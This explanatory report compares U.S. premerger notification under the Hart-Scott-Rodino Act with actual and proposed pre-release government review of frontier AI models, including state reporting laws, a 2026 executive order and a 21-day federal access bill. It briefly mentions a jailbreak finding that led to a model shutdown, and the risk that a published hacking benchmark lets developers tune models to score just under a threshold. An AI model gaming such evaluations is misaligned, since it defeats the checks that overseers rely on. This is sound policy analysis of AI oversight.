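# Premerger notification and waiting periods as a model for frontier AI oversight

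## What is a notify-and-wait rule?

A notify-and-wait rule is a legal duty to tell a public authority about a planned act and then wait a fixed period before doing it. The act may then go ahead unless the authority has extended the wait or stopped the act. The best-known American example is the Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (the HSR Act), which requires companies planning a large merger to notify the federal antitrust agencies and wait, usually 30 days, before closing. The agencies can extend the wait by demanding more documents, but they need a court order to block the deal.

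In 2026, American officials, AI companies and advocacy groups were arguing over a similar waiting period for the most capable AI models, during which the government could examine a model after it is ready but before its public release. A mandatory waiting period would fall between two more familiar kinds of law, reporting rules and licensing. A reporting rule requires a company to publish or file information but lets it act immediately, while licensing makes the act unlawful until the authority approves it.

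### The model and the ways of releasing it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines the term by danger as well as capability, covering models that are built on broad data, can be adapted to many tasks, and have abilities that could pose severe risks to public safety, such as letting a non-expert design a biological weapon. The paper deliberately says "could" because a developer may not know what a model can do until well after training. It also acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise for a regulation.

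A statute needs a threshold that a company can check for itself, and American bills have often based it on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that. Belfield grants that regulating by capability would be more direct. But governments often learn of a capability only after training, or even after release, so they use compute as a stand-in. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes other elements a legal definition can include, such as capability metrics and the context of deployment.

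A developer can put a finished model into use in three ways. The first is internal use, by the developer's own staff. The second is hosted release, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and gives customers access through a chat service or programming interface that it can later restrict or shut down. The third is publishing the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies. Unlike a wait before hosted release, a wait before publishing the weights therefore covers the last point at which stopping would work. Internal use makes it hard to decide when a waiting period should start. As Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, companies use their models internally and test them on a small scale before wide release, so development has no clear end.

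### One developer under three regimes

Suppose that a developer finishes a model above the threshold on 1 March and wants to sell access to it as a hosted service.

Under a reporting rule, an AI developer can write up its safety tests, post the document on its website and release the model the same afternoon. If an official reads the document a month later and objects to it, the model has already been on sale for that month. The official may be able to seek a penalty for a false or missing report, but the reporting requirement does not delay the release.

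Under a notify-and-wait rule, the developer files on 1 March, and the waiting period starts if the filing is complete. If the period is 30 days, the service can open at the end of the month. Before then, the authority can end the wait early if it decides the model is unremarkable (early termination), delay the opening to examine the model for longer (second-stage review), or try to stop the release. If it does nothing, the developer can open the service on schedule without hearing from the authority.

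Under licensing, the developer also files on 1 March, but it doesn't know when it can release the model. It has to satisfy the authority that the model meets a standard, and the authority may take six weeks or six months to decide. A statute can set a target date for the decision, but even if the authority misses it, the developer cannot lawfully release the model until it has approval.

Four questions separate these regimes.

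| | Reporting rule | Notify-and-wait rule | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer wait? | No | Yes, for a fixed period | Yes, until the authority approves |
| What does silence mean? | Nothing | The release may go ahead | The release stays unlawful |
| Who must justify the outcome? | Nobody, before release | The authority, if it wants to stop the release | The developer |
| Who can stop the release? | Only the developer, under this rule | The authority or a court, as the statute provides | The authority, by withholding approval |

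The question about silence is the easiest to overlook and probably the most important. A notify-and-wait rule and a licensing rule both make the developer wait, and the two statutes can look much alike on a quick reading. They differ in the default outcome, which is what the law provides if the authority has not acted by the deadline.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is now the standard example of a licensing authority, but it began with something close to a notify-and-wait rule. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, recounts that the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and that Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962. Under the 1938 Act, an application took effect after 60 days if the FDA did not act on it. The 1962 amendments instead required the FDA to approve an application before it could take effect.

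The default outcome also determines who bears the consequences when the office is slow or short of staff. Under a notify-and-wait rule, the developer can go ahead even if nobody has read the filing, so the public bears the risk, whereas under licensing the developer has to wait for approval.

The burden of justification usually falls on whoever wants to change the default outcome, but a legislature could assign it differently. For instance, it could let a release go ahead on day 30 and still require the developer to file a reasoned case that the model is safe. A legislature could also require a wait without giving officials the power to stop a release. The wait would still give them time to warn the owners of vulnerable systems or try to change the developer's mind.

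### Reporting rules already on the books

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is almost purely a reporting rule. Its text, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model, so the developer in the example could post its report and open its service in the same minute. If it already publishes a system card, the technical document that commonly accompanies a new model, it can put the required information there.

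The basic report gives only the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a few similar items. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that about five to eight companies fall under the law.

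In SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which covers both hosted release and published weights but not internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. None of these duties requires a developer to hold a model back while anyone reviews its disclosures. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains the design as a way to produce evidence for future policy. In its account, the state relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check the claims.

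New York has followed California with a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the safety frameworks and transparency reports under the two laws as identical. But New York gives developers 72 hours to disclose a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services oversees the RAISE Act.

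The European Union's AI Act requires notification but imposes no waiting period. Under Article 52, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for that category, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so the notice can fall due before training has finished. The two weeks are a deadline for sending the notice, not a review period, and the provider need not wait for the Commission's response before releasing the model. The EU rule covers smaller models than the American ones do. Its compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU can also designate smaller models directly.

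### Licensing as the earlier idea

Licensing drew support before any of these state laws passed. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. The paper by Anderljung and colleagues appeared the same year, with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities and institutes. It treated reporting as one building block of regulation and licences as one of several possible ways to enforce safety standards.

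The paper distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. The case for licensing development was that thieves can steal a model before release, and that a developer can do a great deal with a model it never releases. The paper argued that either licence suited only the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that licensing might have been too burdensome for the risk posed by the models of 2023.

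In 2024, researchers examined what a licensing system would need to work. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) used the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on to the next step. They doubted that a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI. A drug is an identifiable molecule, its possible injuries are mostly familiar, and a firm can hardly hide a clinical trial. With frontier AI, it is hard to say what the product is, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, and many actors carry out the relevant activity.

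A notify-and-wait rule only partly avoids this objection. The developer no longer has to prove safety with immature tests, but an authority that wanted to stop a release would have to rely on the same tests to make its case.

*Certified Safe* was more hopeful, partly because so few companies can afford to train such models. It modelled its proposal on aircraft type certification. A regulator would authorise the training run, agree with the developer during training on a list of requirements and experiments, and permit deployment once the experiments showed that the model met the requirements. Belfield arranged the options in order of increasing strictness. Companies would start by notifying the government of planned training runs. Risk assessments would follow, and eventually companies might need a regulator's approval before starting a run. Similarly, companies would at first share test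 results with the government, and later a regulator would use those results to decide whether to authorise release.

Legislatures have so far adopted the less demanding forms of oversight. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed while the moderate ones became law. Legislators cut even a requirement to hire outside evaluators from the final versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although Illinois has since adopted one.

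Talk of licensing returned briefly in 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process in which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June was much milder. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for government review of up to 30 days before release.

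### What already lies in between

American discussions of such a review often mention two federal bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency, also works on cybersecurity, and it comes up because much of the government's worry about new models concerns hacking. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that argues against coercive federal review, discussed a plan reported in May 2026 to give the NSA first access to new models. Because that plan was still under discussion, it is weak evidence of what the June order gave the agency.

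The same James Madison Institute article discusses a suggestion by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier for a notify-and-wait arrangement that would not be legally binding. Companies would agree to share with CAISI any model that has materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, so that the government could identify threats and coordinate a response through existing channels.

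Nobody appears to have proposed applying the whole HSR process to AI, with a compulsory filing, a fixed wait for everyone, a longer examination for a few, and a court as the only way to block. Some proposals contain parts of it. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines provision by provision, would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory. As in merger review, the developer could go ahead if the deadline passed, but the government would have no power to block a release. A blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would let the government go to court to block or halt the development, internal deployment or use of a model, which covers much more than release. It would also have the government examine each covered developer from the outset, whereas the HSR Act relies on a filing for each deal.

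## How does premerger notification work in the United States?

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibited mergers that would substantially lessen competition long before Congress passed the HSR Act in 1976. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice enforce Section 7. Before the HSR Act, they often learned of a merger only after it had closed, and undoing it then took years.

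### Seventeen years to undo a merger

The case that dominated the debate in Congress concerned El Paso Natural Gas, the only supplier of gas to California. A smaller company, Pacific Northwest Pipeline, had surplus gas and wanted to sell it there, so El Paso bought the company. Baer (1996), then director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, described what followed in a speech for the Act's twentieth anniversary. The Justice Department challenged the purchase after it had happened and took seven years to win in the Supreme Court. The Court ordered El Paso to give up the company "without delay", but doing so took another ten years. By one estimate, El Paso made $10 million in profit for every year it kept the illegal acquisition.

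Most cases were shorter, but Congress found that challenges to completed mergers lasted five to six years on average. The government won about 90% of its merger cases in that period, but a study by Professor Elzinga, cited by Baer, judged the remedy unsuccessful or deficient in 90% of the cases it examined. Elzinga counted only four as successes, and in three of those the government had stopped the merger before it closed. Once a deal closes, the buyer combines the two firms' equipment, sells some of it and moves or dismisses staff, so a court may find no separate company left to restore.

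The government could ask a court for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps a deal from closing while the case goes on. Between 1956 and 1971 it challenged 167 mergers but sought such an order in only 50. Baer inferred that the agencies had detected close to 70% of the problem mergers too late, though government lawyers may have had other reasons for not asking.

In 1969 the FTC tried its own notification programme, but it had no power to make companies wait before closing a deal. Even when FTC staff heard of a deal in advance, they could seldom gather the evidence for an injunction before it closed, and the companies had no reason to answer quickly or delay closing. Baer was defending a programme he helped to run, so his praise for the HSR Act needs some discounting. But the 1969 programme was the FTC's own failure, and it is good evidence that notice without a waiting period did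 not solve the problem.

He compared this with a later gas case. In 1995 Questar, the only company carrying gas to Salt Lake City, planned to buy half of Kern River, its one potential rival there. The HSR Act gave the FTC time to investigate before the deal closed. The matter ended within months, when the commissioners authorized a suit and the companies dropped the deal.

### Who has to file

The Act covers only large deals, and its dollar thresholds rise each year with gross national product. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) gives the current figures, which apply to deals closing on or after 17 February 2026, according to Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026* (2026).

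| Value of what the buyer would hold after the deal | Must the companies file? |
|---|---|
| $133.9 million or less | No |
| More than $133.9 million, up to $535.5 million | Generally yes, if one side has annual sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million |
| More than $535.5 million | Yes, whatever the size of the companies |

The value in the first column includes anything the buyer already owns in the target. Collins (2025) points out in *Merger Antitrust Law*, a course guide for Georgetown law students, that buying a single share can therefore require a filing if it takes the buyer's total holding over the threshold.

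The Act (15 U.S.C. § 18a) exempts some deals above the thresholds, including ordinary purchases of goods and real estate, stakes of up to 10% held purely as an investment, and certain bank mergers that already need another regulator's approval. The FTC may also exempt other kinds of deal by rule if they are unlikely to break the antitrust laws. It used this power in 1979, after only a year's experience with the programme, to exempt a large number of very small deals.

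The agencies can investigate and challenge a deal under the Clayton Act even if it needs no filing, as they could before 1976. They have become concerned about deals that companies structure to avoid filing.

### What they file

The buyer and the seller each submit a form. According to The Global Legal Post's *Law Over Borders Comparative Guide* (2026), they describe themselves and the deal, and attach the agreement, their financial statements and any analyses they have made of the deal's effect on competition. Collins considers the internal business documents the most important part of the filing in most cases. When a filing is incomplete, the usual reason is that some of these documents are missing.

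Each company states in writing, under penalty of perjury, that its filing is true and that it intends in good faith to complete the deal. It can file before there is a final contract if it has a sufficiently detailed term sheet. Preparing the filing typically takes about ten business days from signing, though the work depends on the form. A longer form introduced in 2025 is no longer required, because a federal court vacated it in February 2026.

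The buyer normally pays a fee, which in 2026 runs from $35,000 for the smallest reportable deals to $2.46 million for those worth $5.869 billion or more.

Under the Act, the form must contain what the agencies need to determine whether the deal "may, if consummated, violate the antitrust laws". The agencies use the form to screen mergers, and companies do not have to prove in it that their merger is lawful. If the agencies are still concerned after reading it, they can ask for more information.

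### The first 30 days

The Act sets no filing deadline, so companies choose when the process begins. The waiting period starts when both agencies have received completed forms from both sides, along with the fee. A company that cannot complete its form may send what it has with a written explanation of what is missing.

Hostile takeovers needed a different rule, because a target could block an unwanted bid by never filing if the waiting period began only after both companies had filed. For a tender offer, which is a public offer to buy shares directly from shareholders, the waiting period therefore starts when the bidder files, even if the target has not.

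The first waiting period is usually 30 calendar days. It is 15 days for all-cash offers and bankruptcy sales, where a long delay could do more damage. If the period would end on a weekend or public holiday, it runs to the next business day. During the wait, the companies can plan how to combine their operations, but the buyer may not close the deal or start to control the other company.

The two agencies first have to settle which of them will take the case, a step known as clearance. Baer reported that clearance had once taken an average of more than 17 of the 30 days, counting both disputed and easy cases, and that new procedures in 1995 had cut this to about ten.

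The chosen agency's staff then ask the companies for more information, which the companies may refuse to give at this stage. The staff also call customers and competitors, and usually invite the companies to explain why the deal is harmless. Collins advises companies to always accept that invitation.

If neither agency has concerns about a merger, they can end the waiting period before day 30. This is called early termination, and the agencies must publish a notice of it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Companies may request early termination but have no right to it. For decades the agencies routinely granted it when neither wanted to review a deal. The Biden administration suspended the practice for most of its term, so even mergers that raised no concerns had to wait the full period. The second Trump administration has resumed it.

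If the agencies do nothing, the wait expires and the companies can close without any decision in their favour.

### The second request

An agency that wants to investigate a deal further must send each company a second request, a long demand for documents and data, before the initial waiting period ends. It does not need a judge's permission, and the Act does not require it to show that the merger is probably illegal. The Global Legal Post estimates that a response typically takes months and includes millions of documents.

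After a second request, the companies may not close their deal until they have answered it and waited a further 30 days, or ten for a cash tender offer. (In 1996 the usual period was 20 days.) Collins notes that a second request is not compulsory in the way a subpoena is, because nobody can punish a company merely for declining to answer. But the company cannot lawfully close its deal without answering.

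Baer credited this rule with making merger investigations more efficient. A company investigated after a merger gains from every month of delay, as El Paso did, but before a merger, delay keeps the company from the deal it wants, so it has reason to produce the documents quickly. He said the agencies got a degree of cooperation they rarely saw when investigating completed mergers.

The weak point is deciding when a company's response is complete enough. The Act requires "substantial compliance" but does not define it. Its two main sponsors, Senator Hart and Representative Rodino, said they meant a standard of reasonableness. According to Collins, the agencies have sometimes excused only trivial omissions, even where the missing documents would have proved little. A company can take its complaint to a senior official who has no direct role in deciding whether to challenge its deal.

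Courts have given little guidance on the standard. Baer knew of one compliance dispute that had reached federal court in the Act's first 20 years, and the FTC won it. Collins, however, writes that the courts have never had to address the standard, and he thinks they came closest in a 2005 dispute. Blockbuster was making a hostile bid for a rival video chain, Hollywood Video, when the FTC went to court claiming that Blockbuster had not complied. Blockbuster filed an opposing brief, which Collins wrote as its lead counsel, and the FTC soon settled for a short extension. Both sides usually prefer such a compromise, so they still negotiate what the standard means.

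### Only a court can block the deal

Only a federal district court can extend the wait beyond the second waiting period, and only if a company has failed to comply substantially.

By then the agency has usually either closed its investigation or agreed to a settlement, most often requiring the companies to sell part of the combined business. Some companies abandon the deal, as the drugstore chains Rite Aid and Revco did in 1996 after the FTC authorized a suit against their merger. To stop companies that still want to go ahead, the agency has to persuade a federal district judge to issue a preliminary injunction. The Act speeds this up by having the chief judge of the appeals court assign a judge to the case.

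At that hearing the agency relies on the Clayton Act and the other antitrust laws. The HSR Act gives the agency notice and time to review a merger, but contains no test for which mergers are harmful. Congress could leave one out in 1976 because earlier laws already had one. Other merger systems give the agency more power. The European Commission, for example, can block a pending merger by its own decision.

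The end of the waiting period does not amount to approval, because under the Act neither an agency's action nor its failure to act bars a later suit. The agencies may still sue after the deal closes, and the FTC can also challenge a completed merger in its own administrative proceedings and order the company to sell what it bought. The Global Legal Post calls a suit after expiry "highly unusual", although early in the Biden administration the agencies sent some companies letters warning that it remained possible. Companies therefore know when they may close and can be fairly confident that the government won't challenge the deal afterwards, but they have no legal protection if it does.

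### Penalties and confidentiality

The original penalty for breaking the Act was up to $10,000 a day. Adjusted for inflation, the maximum is now $53,088 a day, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds Announced* (2026). The maximum did not rise in 2026 because the federal shutdown left the government without the October 2025 price data needed to adjust it, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* reports. Officers and directors can be liable as well as the company.

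A buyer can incur the penalty by not filing, by claiming an exemption that does not apply, or by leaving required documents out of the form. A buyer that files properly can still incur it through what lawyers call gun-jumping, which is starting to run the other company during the waiting period, for instance by influencing its bids or contracts.

The penalties are modest for a very large company. If it filed and closed on the same day, and the violation ended with the 30-day wait, the maximum penalty would be about $1.6 million, which is less than the filing fee for the largest deals. A violation that continued for a year would cost up to about $19.4 million. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, so fines are not the only deterrent. Nearly all alleged violators have settled, and Collins found only one case decided on the merits. The FTC lost that case in 2023 because Louisiana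 had approved the hospital purchases, and federal antitrust law exempts some deals that a state has approved.

The filings are confidential. The public cannot obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agencies may not publish them except as relevant to an administrative or court proceeding. Congress can see them, and a few states now require companies to send copies to the state's attorney general. Secrecy lets the agencies ask for candid business plans that a company would never show its rivals, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how well the staff read the filings. California's AI law, by contrast, relies on published reports.

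### Two ways to stretch the clock

The agencies sometimes need more than 30 days to resolve a concern that does not warrant a full investigation. In that case, the companies can withdraw their filing and submit it again, which practitioners call "pull and refile". This starts a new 30-day wait, and a company may accept the delay because the extra time could help it avoid a second request.

The other device is a timing agreement, a contract in which the companies promise not to close until some time after the statutory wait has ended. The agencies almost always ask for one during a second-request investigation because they consider 30 days too short to read the answers and reach a decision. Collins finds this view partly justified and says companies can usually persuade the agencies to accept an extra 60 days, or even 30. The FTC holds that an agreement cannot extend the statutory wait, so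 a company that closed after that wait but before the agreed date would break its contract with the agency but would not owe the daily penalty.

Companies sign agreements giving the agency extra time because refusing is risky. According to Collins, an agency that is refused typically prepares for litigation and threatens to stop discussing the merits or a settlement.

Neither device helps much when the companies change the deal late in the review, for example by offering to sell some stores to a third party. The documents the companies have already submitted concern the original deal, and the agencies have no mechanism to extend the waiting period to study the altered one. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) asks whether such changes should require a new or supplemental filing.

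### One merger, day by day

Suppose that two companies agree to a $1 billion merger and the FTC decides to investigate it in depth.

| Day | What happens | May they close? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both companies file complete forms and the buyer pays the fee | No |
| 1–29 | The FTC takes the case and its staff question the companies, customers and competitors | Only if the agencies grant early termination |
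| 30 | The FTC issues a second request | No |
| 31–149 | The companies collect documents and data | No |
| 150 | Both companies certify substantial compliance, and the final 30 days begin | No |
| 180 | The wait expires | Yes, unless a court has intervened |

The FTC uses 60 of the 180 days. The companies spend the other 120 answering the FTC, and if they answered in half that time, they would be free to close on day 120. If the FTC successfully disputed that they had complied by day 150, the final 30 days would not yet have started.

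If the companies had withdrawn and refiled on day 30, each later step would have come a month later and the wait would have ended on day 210. Adding a 60-day timing agreement would have extended the wait to day 270, nine months after the first filing. For a merger that raises no concern, the process ends by day 30.

### What keeps it between reporting and licensing

The HSR Act depends on three features that a legislature could separate. The first is a compulsory waiting period with a fixed end date. Without a compulsory wait, the Act would work much like the FTC's 1969 programme, and officials would again learn about deals without having time to stop them. If the wait had no end date, companies would need a decision from the agency before they could act, as they do under licensing.

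The ordinary wait is short because the agencies can decide, on suspicion, which mergers need a longer second stage of review. If every merger got the same review, Congress would have had to choose between 30 days, which is too short for a difficult case, and something like six months for everyone.

To block a merger, an agency has to justify doing so in court with more than suspicion, whereas an applicant for a licence has to satisfy the regulator. In practice the difference is smaller, because delay alone can make a deal fall through. Critics have long complained that the agencies can hold up a merger until the companies accept terms that no judge would have imposed. Baer conceded that the agencies had "some leverage" but thought the complaint largely overstated, since a company can appeal against an unreasonable request. But an appeal also takes time, and a company whose deal cannot survive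 another three months may give in without the agency having to prove its case.

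## Which frontier AI rules and bills already set a notice period?

No federal statute makes an AI developer wait before releasing a model. In December 2026, an executive order invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access, and two bills proposed making early access compulsory. The Senate bill sets the period at 21 days, and the House bill sets it at 30 days, with a possible 30 more. The other prominent proposals mostly rely on reports, audits and emergency powers.

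### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of the order concerns defending government and private computer systems. Section 3, which deals with new AI models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to produce a test and a framework for using it.

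The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good a model is at hacking. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, in consultation with CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers. Because only cyber capabilities count, the order would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

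The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose them. These partners get the model early so they can strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, before attackers have the same tool.

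The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. A developer planning to give its partners a model on 1 April would give the government access on 2 March at the earliest, and could release the model to the public on any date after 1 April. Because 30 days is a maximum, the developer could also offer the government only five days of access.

The length was in dispute before the President signed. A draft in May reportedly asked for 90 days, while some companies wanted 14.

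Antitrust agencies use their 30 days to decide whether to oppose a deal, but the order has no procedure for opposing a model. Its waiting period is mainly useful for finding and fixing weak software. To help with this, the order created a clearinghouse where agencies and companies share newly found vulnerabilities and coordinate patches.

Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use the section as the legal basis for a compulsory review, but it doesn't stop them from using other laws. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue to hold officials to the 30 days. The order also sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part.

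Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who later wrote the House bill, objected on the day of the signing that a purely voluntary order "lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judged that the order still went further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry. Both views can be right, because a company may cooperate with a voluntary scheme out of fear of what the government can do under other laws. The government gave the industry a reason for that fear ten days after the signing.

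### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and it also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. In a letter included in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Senator Mark Warner's office, five Democratic senators write that the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide within hours.

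The department cited an undisclosed national security concern. Officials later described it as a narrow "jailbreak" finding, meaning someone had found a way past a model's safeguards. Anthropic and the department negotiated in private. On 26 June a defined group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls entirely. The senators count eighteen days of shutdown, while De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts nineteen. Both figures fit the dates, depending on whether 12 June is included.

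Lau and colleagues report that the department said it "reserves the right to reevaluate" the matter, that lawmakers of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and that a legal technology firm sued. Warner had his own rival bill to promote, which matters when judging the senators' letter.

The Fable 5 shutdown was nearly the opposite of a notify-and-wait rule. Customers were already using the models, and the order gave them no warning. Nobody knew in advance how long the suspension would last or what would end it. A waiting period might have exposed the jailbreak before customers depended on the model, but people often find jailbreaks after a release, when many more of them are trying.

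OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came closer to the merger pattern. The administration asked OpenAI to limit the new model to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI did so for two weeks from 26 June. It thus held back the general release of a finished product, much as merging companies hold off closing. But no statute set the two-week period. As De Mooy points out, it was unclear when the period had started, what would have justified extending it, and what would have happened when it ran out. Roughly 100 organizations had access in early August, and the government had not published the criteria for choosing them.

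Both episodes happened before the framework that the order called for existed, so neither tests it. They show that, without it, the government could stop a model already on sale and persuade a company to delay another. Both times, the terms came out of private talks.

### The framework that stayed secret

The officials met their deadline of 1 August. The White House then declined to disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Wang (2026) adds in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the test metrics were also undisclosed. Days earlier, Hess (2026) had listed the open questions in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, including how the review would work, which models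 it would cover and whether it would really be voluntary. Because the finished framework was kept secret, the public still had no answers to these questions. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no public version appears to have been released by early December.

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but there is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A published test of hacking skill could show foreign intelligence services which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous and what the agency can detect. It could also help a developer tune a model to score just under the threshold. De Mooy, one of the sharper critics of the secrecy, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified and that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle.

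She objects that the government has kept the procedure secret along with the tests. Export controls on encryption show how to separate the two. For decades the government published the key lengths above which its rules applied, so companies could work out their obligations, but kept its methods for assessing products classified. For AI, officials could publish the categories of capability that lead to a review and keep the test questions secret.

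De Mooy wants the framework to set a maximum review period, with release as the default when it ends, and to require a written reason for any restriction. She also wants developers to be able to contest a decision before a different authority. Without such rules, she argues, the government has only reserved the discretion to act, which depends on relationships and often on politics. The five senators raised similar questions in their letter, asking which officials decide, under what legal authority, and how a company can answer the evidence against its model. They also warned that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available may turn to Chinese ones.

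The secret framework might contain good answers to all of this. De Mooy and the senators based their arguments mainly on events in June and July, before it was finished. But a developer that has never seen the rules cannot plan around them, and neither can its customers. Merger filings are also confidential, but the deadlines, thresholds and grounds for a lawsuit are set out in public law. Publishing when a 30-day clock starts would probably not help a foreign hacker.

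### Senator Warner's 21 days

Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, unveiled a package of AI bills on 21 July, including the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061). King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that the package's two main proposals would together create the first federal mandate for access to frontier models before release.

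The main provision of Warner's bill would require a provider to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before the provider "introduces into interstate or foreign commerce" that model. The NSA would get the weights and the software needed to run its own copy. A merger filing requires far less, only documents about a company. Anyone who stole the model from the NSA would have everything the developer sells. The executive order requires protections for confidentiality and against insider theft when a developer shares a model, but the provision in Warner's bill requiring access to the weights includes no such protections. The bill does limit what researchers using the NSA's test facility may publish.

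The 21 days allow time for testing in that facility, a secure "test-bed". Operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that make software for them, could use it to see how a new model affects their systems before its public release. The NSA would then give the developer guidance on reducing the threats the agency had found.

The developer could ignore the guidance. The bill doesn't require anyone to approve a release, and it gives the NSA no power to refuse one. King & Spalding calls the result a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The firm also notes that the bill doesn't say what happens if the NSA hasn't finished testing after 21 days, how the two sides would settle a disagreement over the results, or how a company would take part in a review that is partly classified.

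The bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. This is broader than the order's test, which covers only hacking skill. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with members from government, industry and elsewhere, would work out which capabilities count. The Board would have up to 120 days after enactment to hold its first meeting, but the duty to give access has no delayed start date, so developers would have to guess for the first few months whether they were covered.

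A provider would also have to register each frontier model with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, before putting it on the market. The provider could contest the need to register. NIST would decide whether a provider had broken the 21-day rule and refer violations to the Attorney General, even though the NSA, not NIST, would know when access began.

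### How the bill counts the fine

A provider that breaks the rule faces a fine of at least $100,000 a day, which is higher than the HSR Act's maximum of $53,088 a day. However, the bill counts the days in an unusual way.

The duty is to give the NSA access, but the fine runs for each day the model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance" that the NSA issues, rather than for each day the model was on sale before the NSA had had its 21 days. The bill sets no deadline for the NSA to issue this guidance.

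A provider that gives full access 21 days before release and hears nothing back has done what the bill requires, so it owes no fine however long the guidance takes. Suppose another provider gives access only five days before release, and the NSA sends its guidance the day before release. That provider has broken the rule, but on a literal reading its fine is zero because the model was never available without the guidance.

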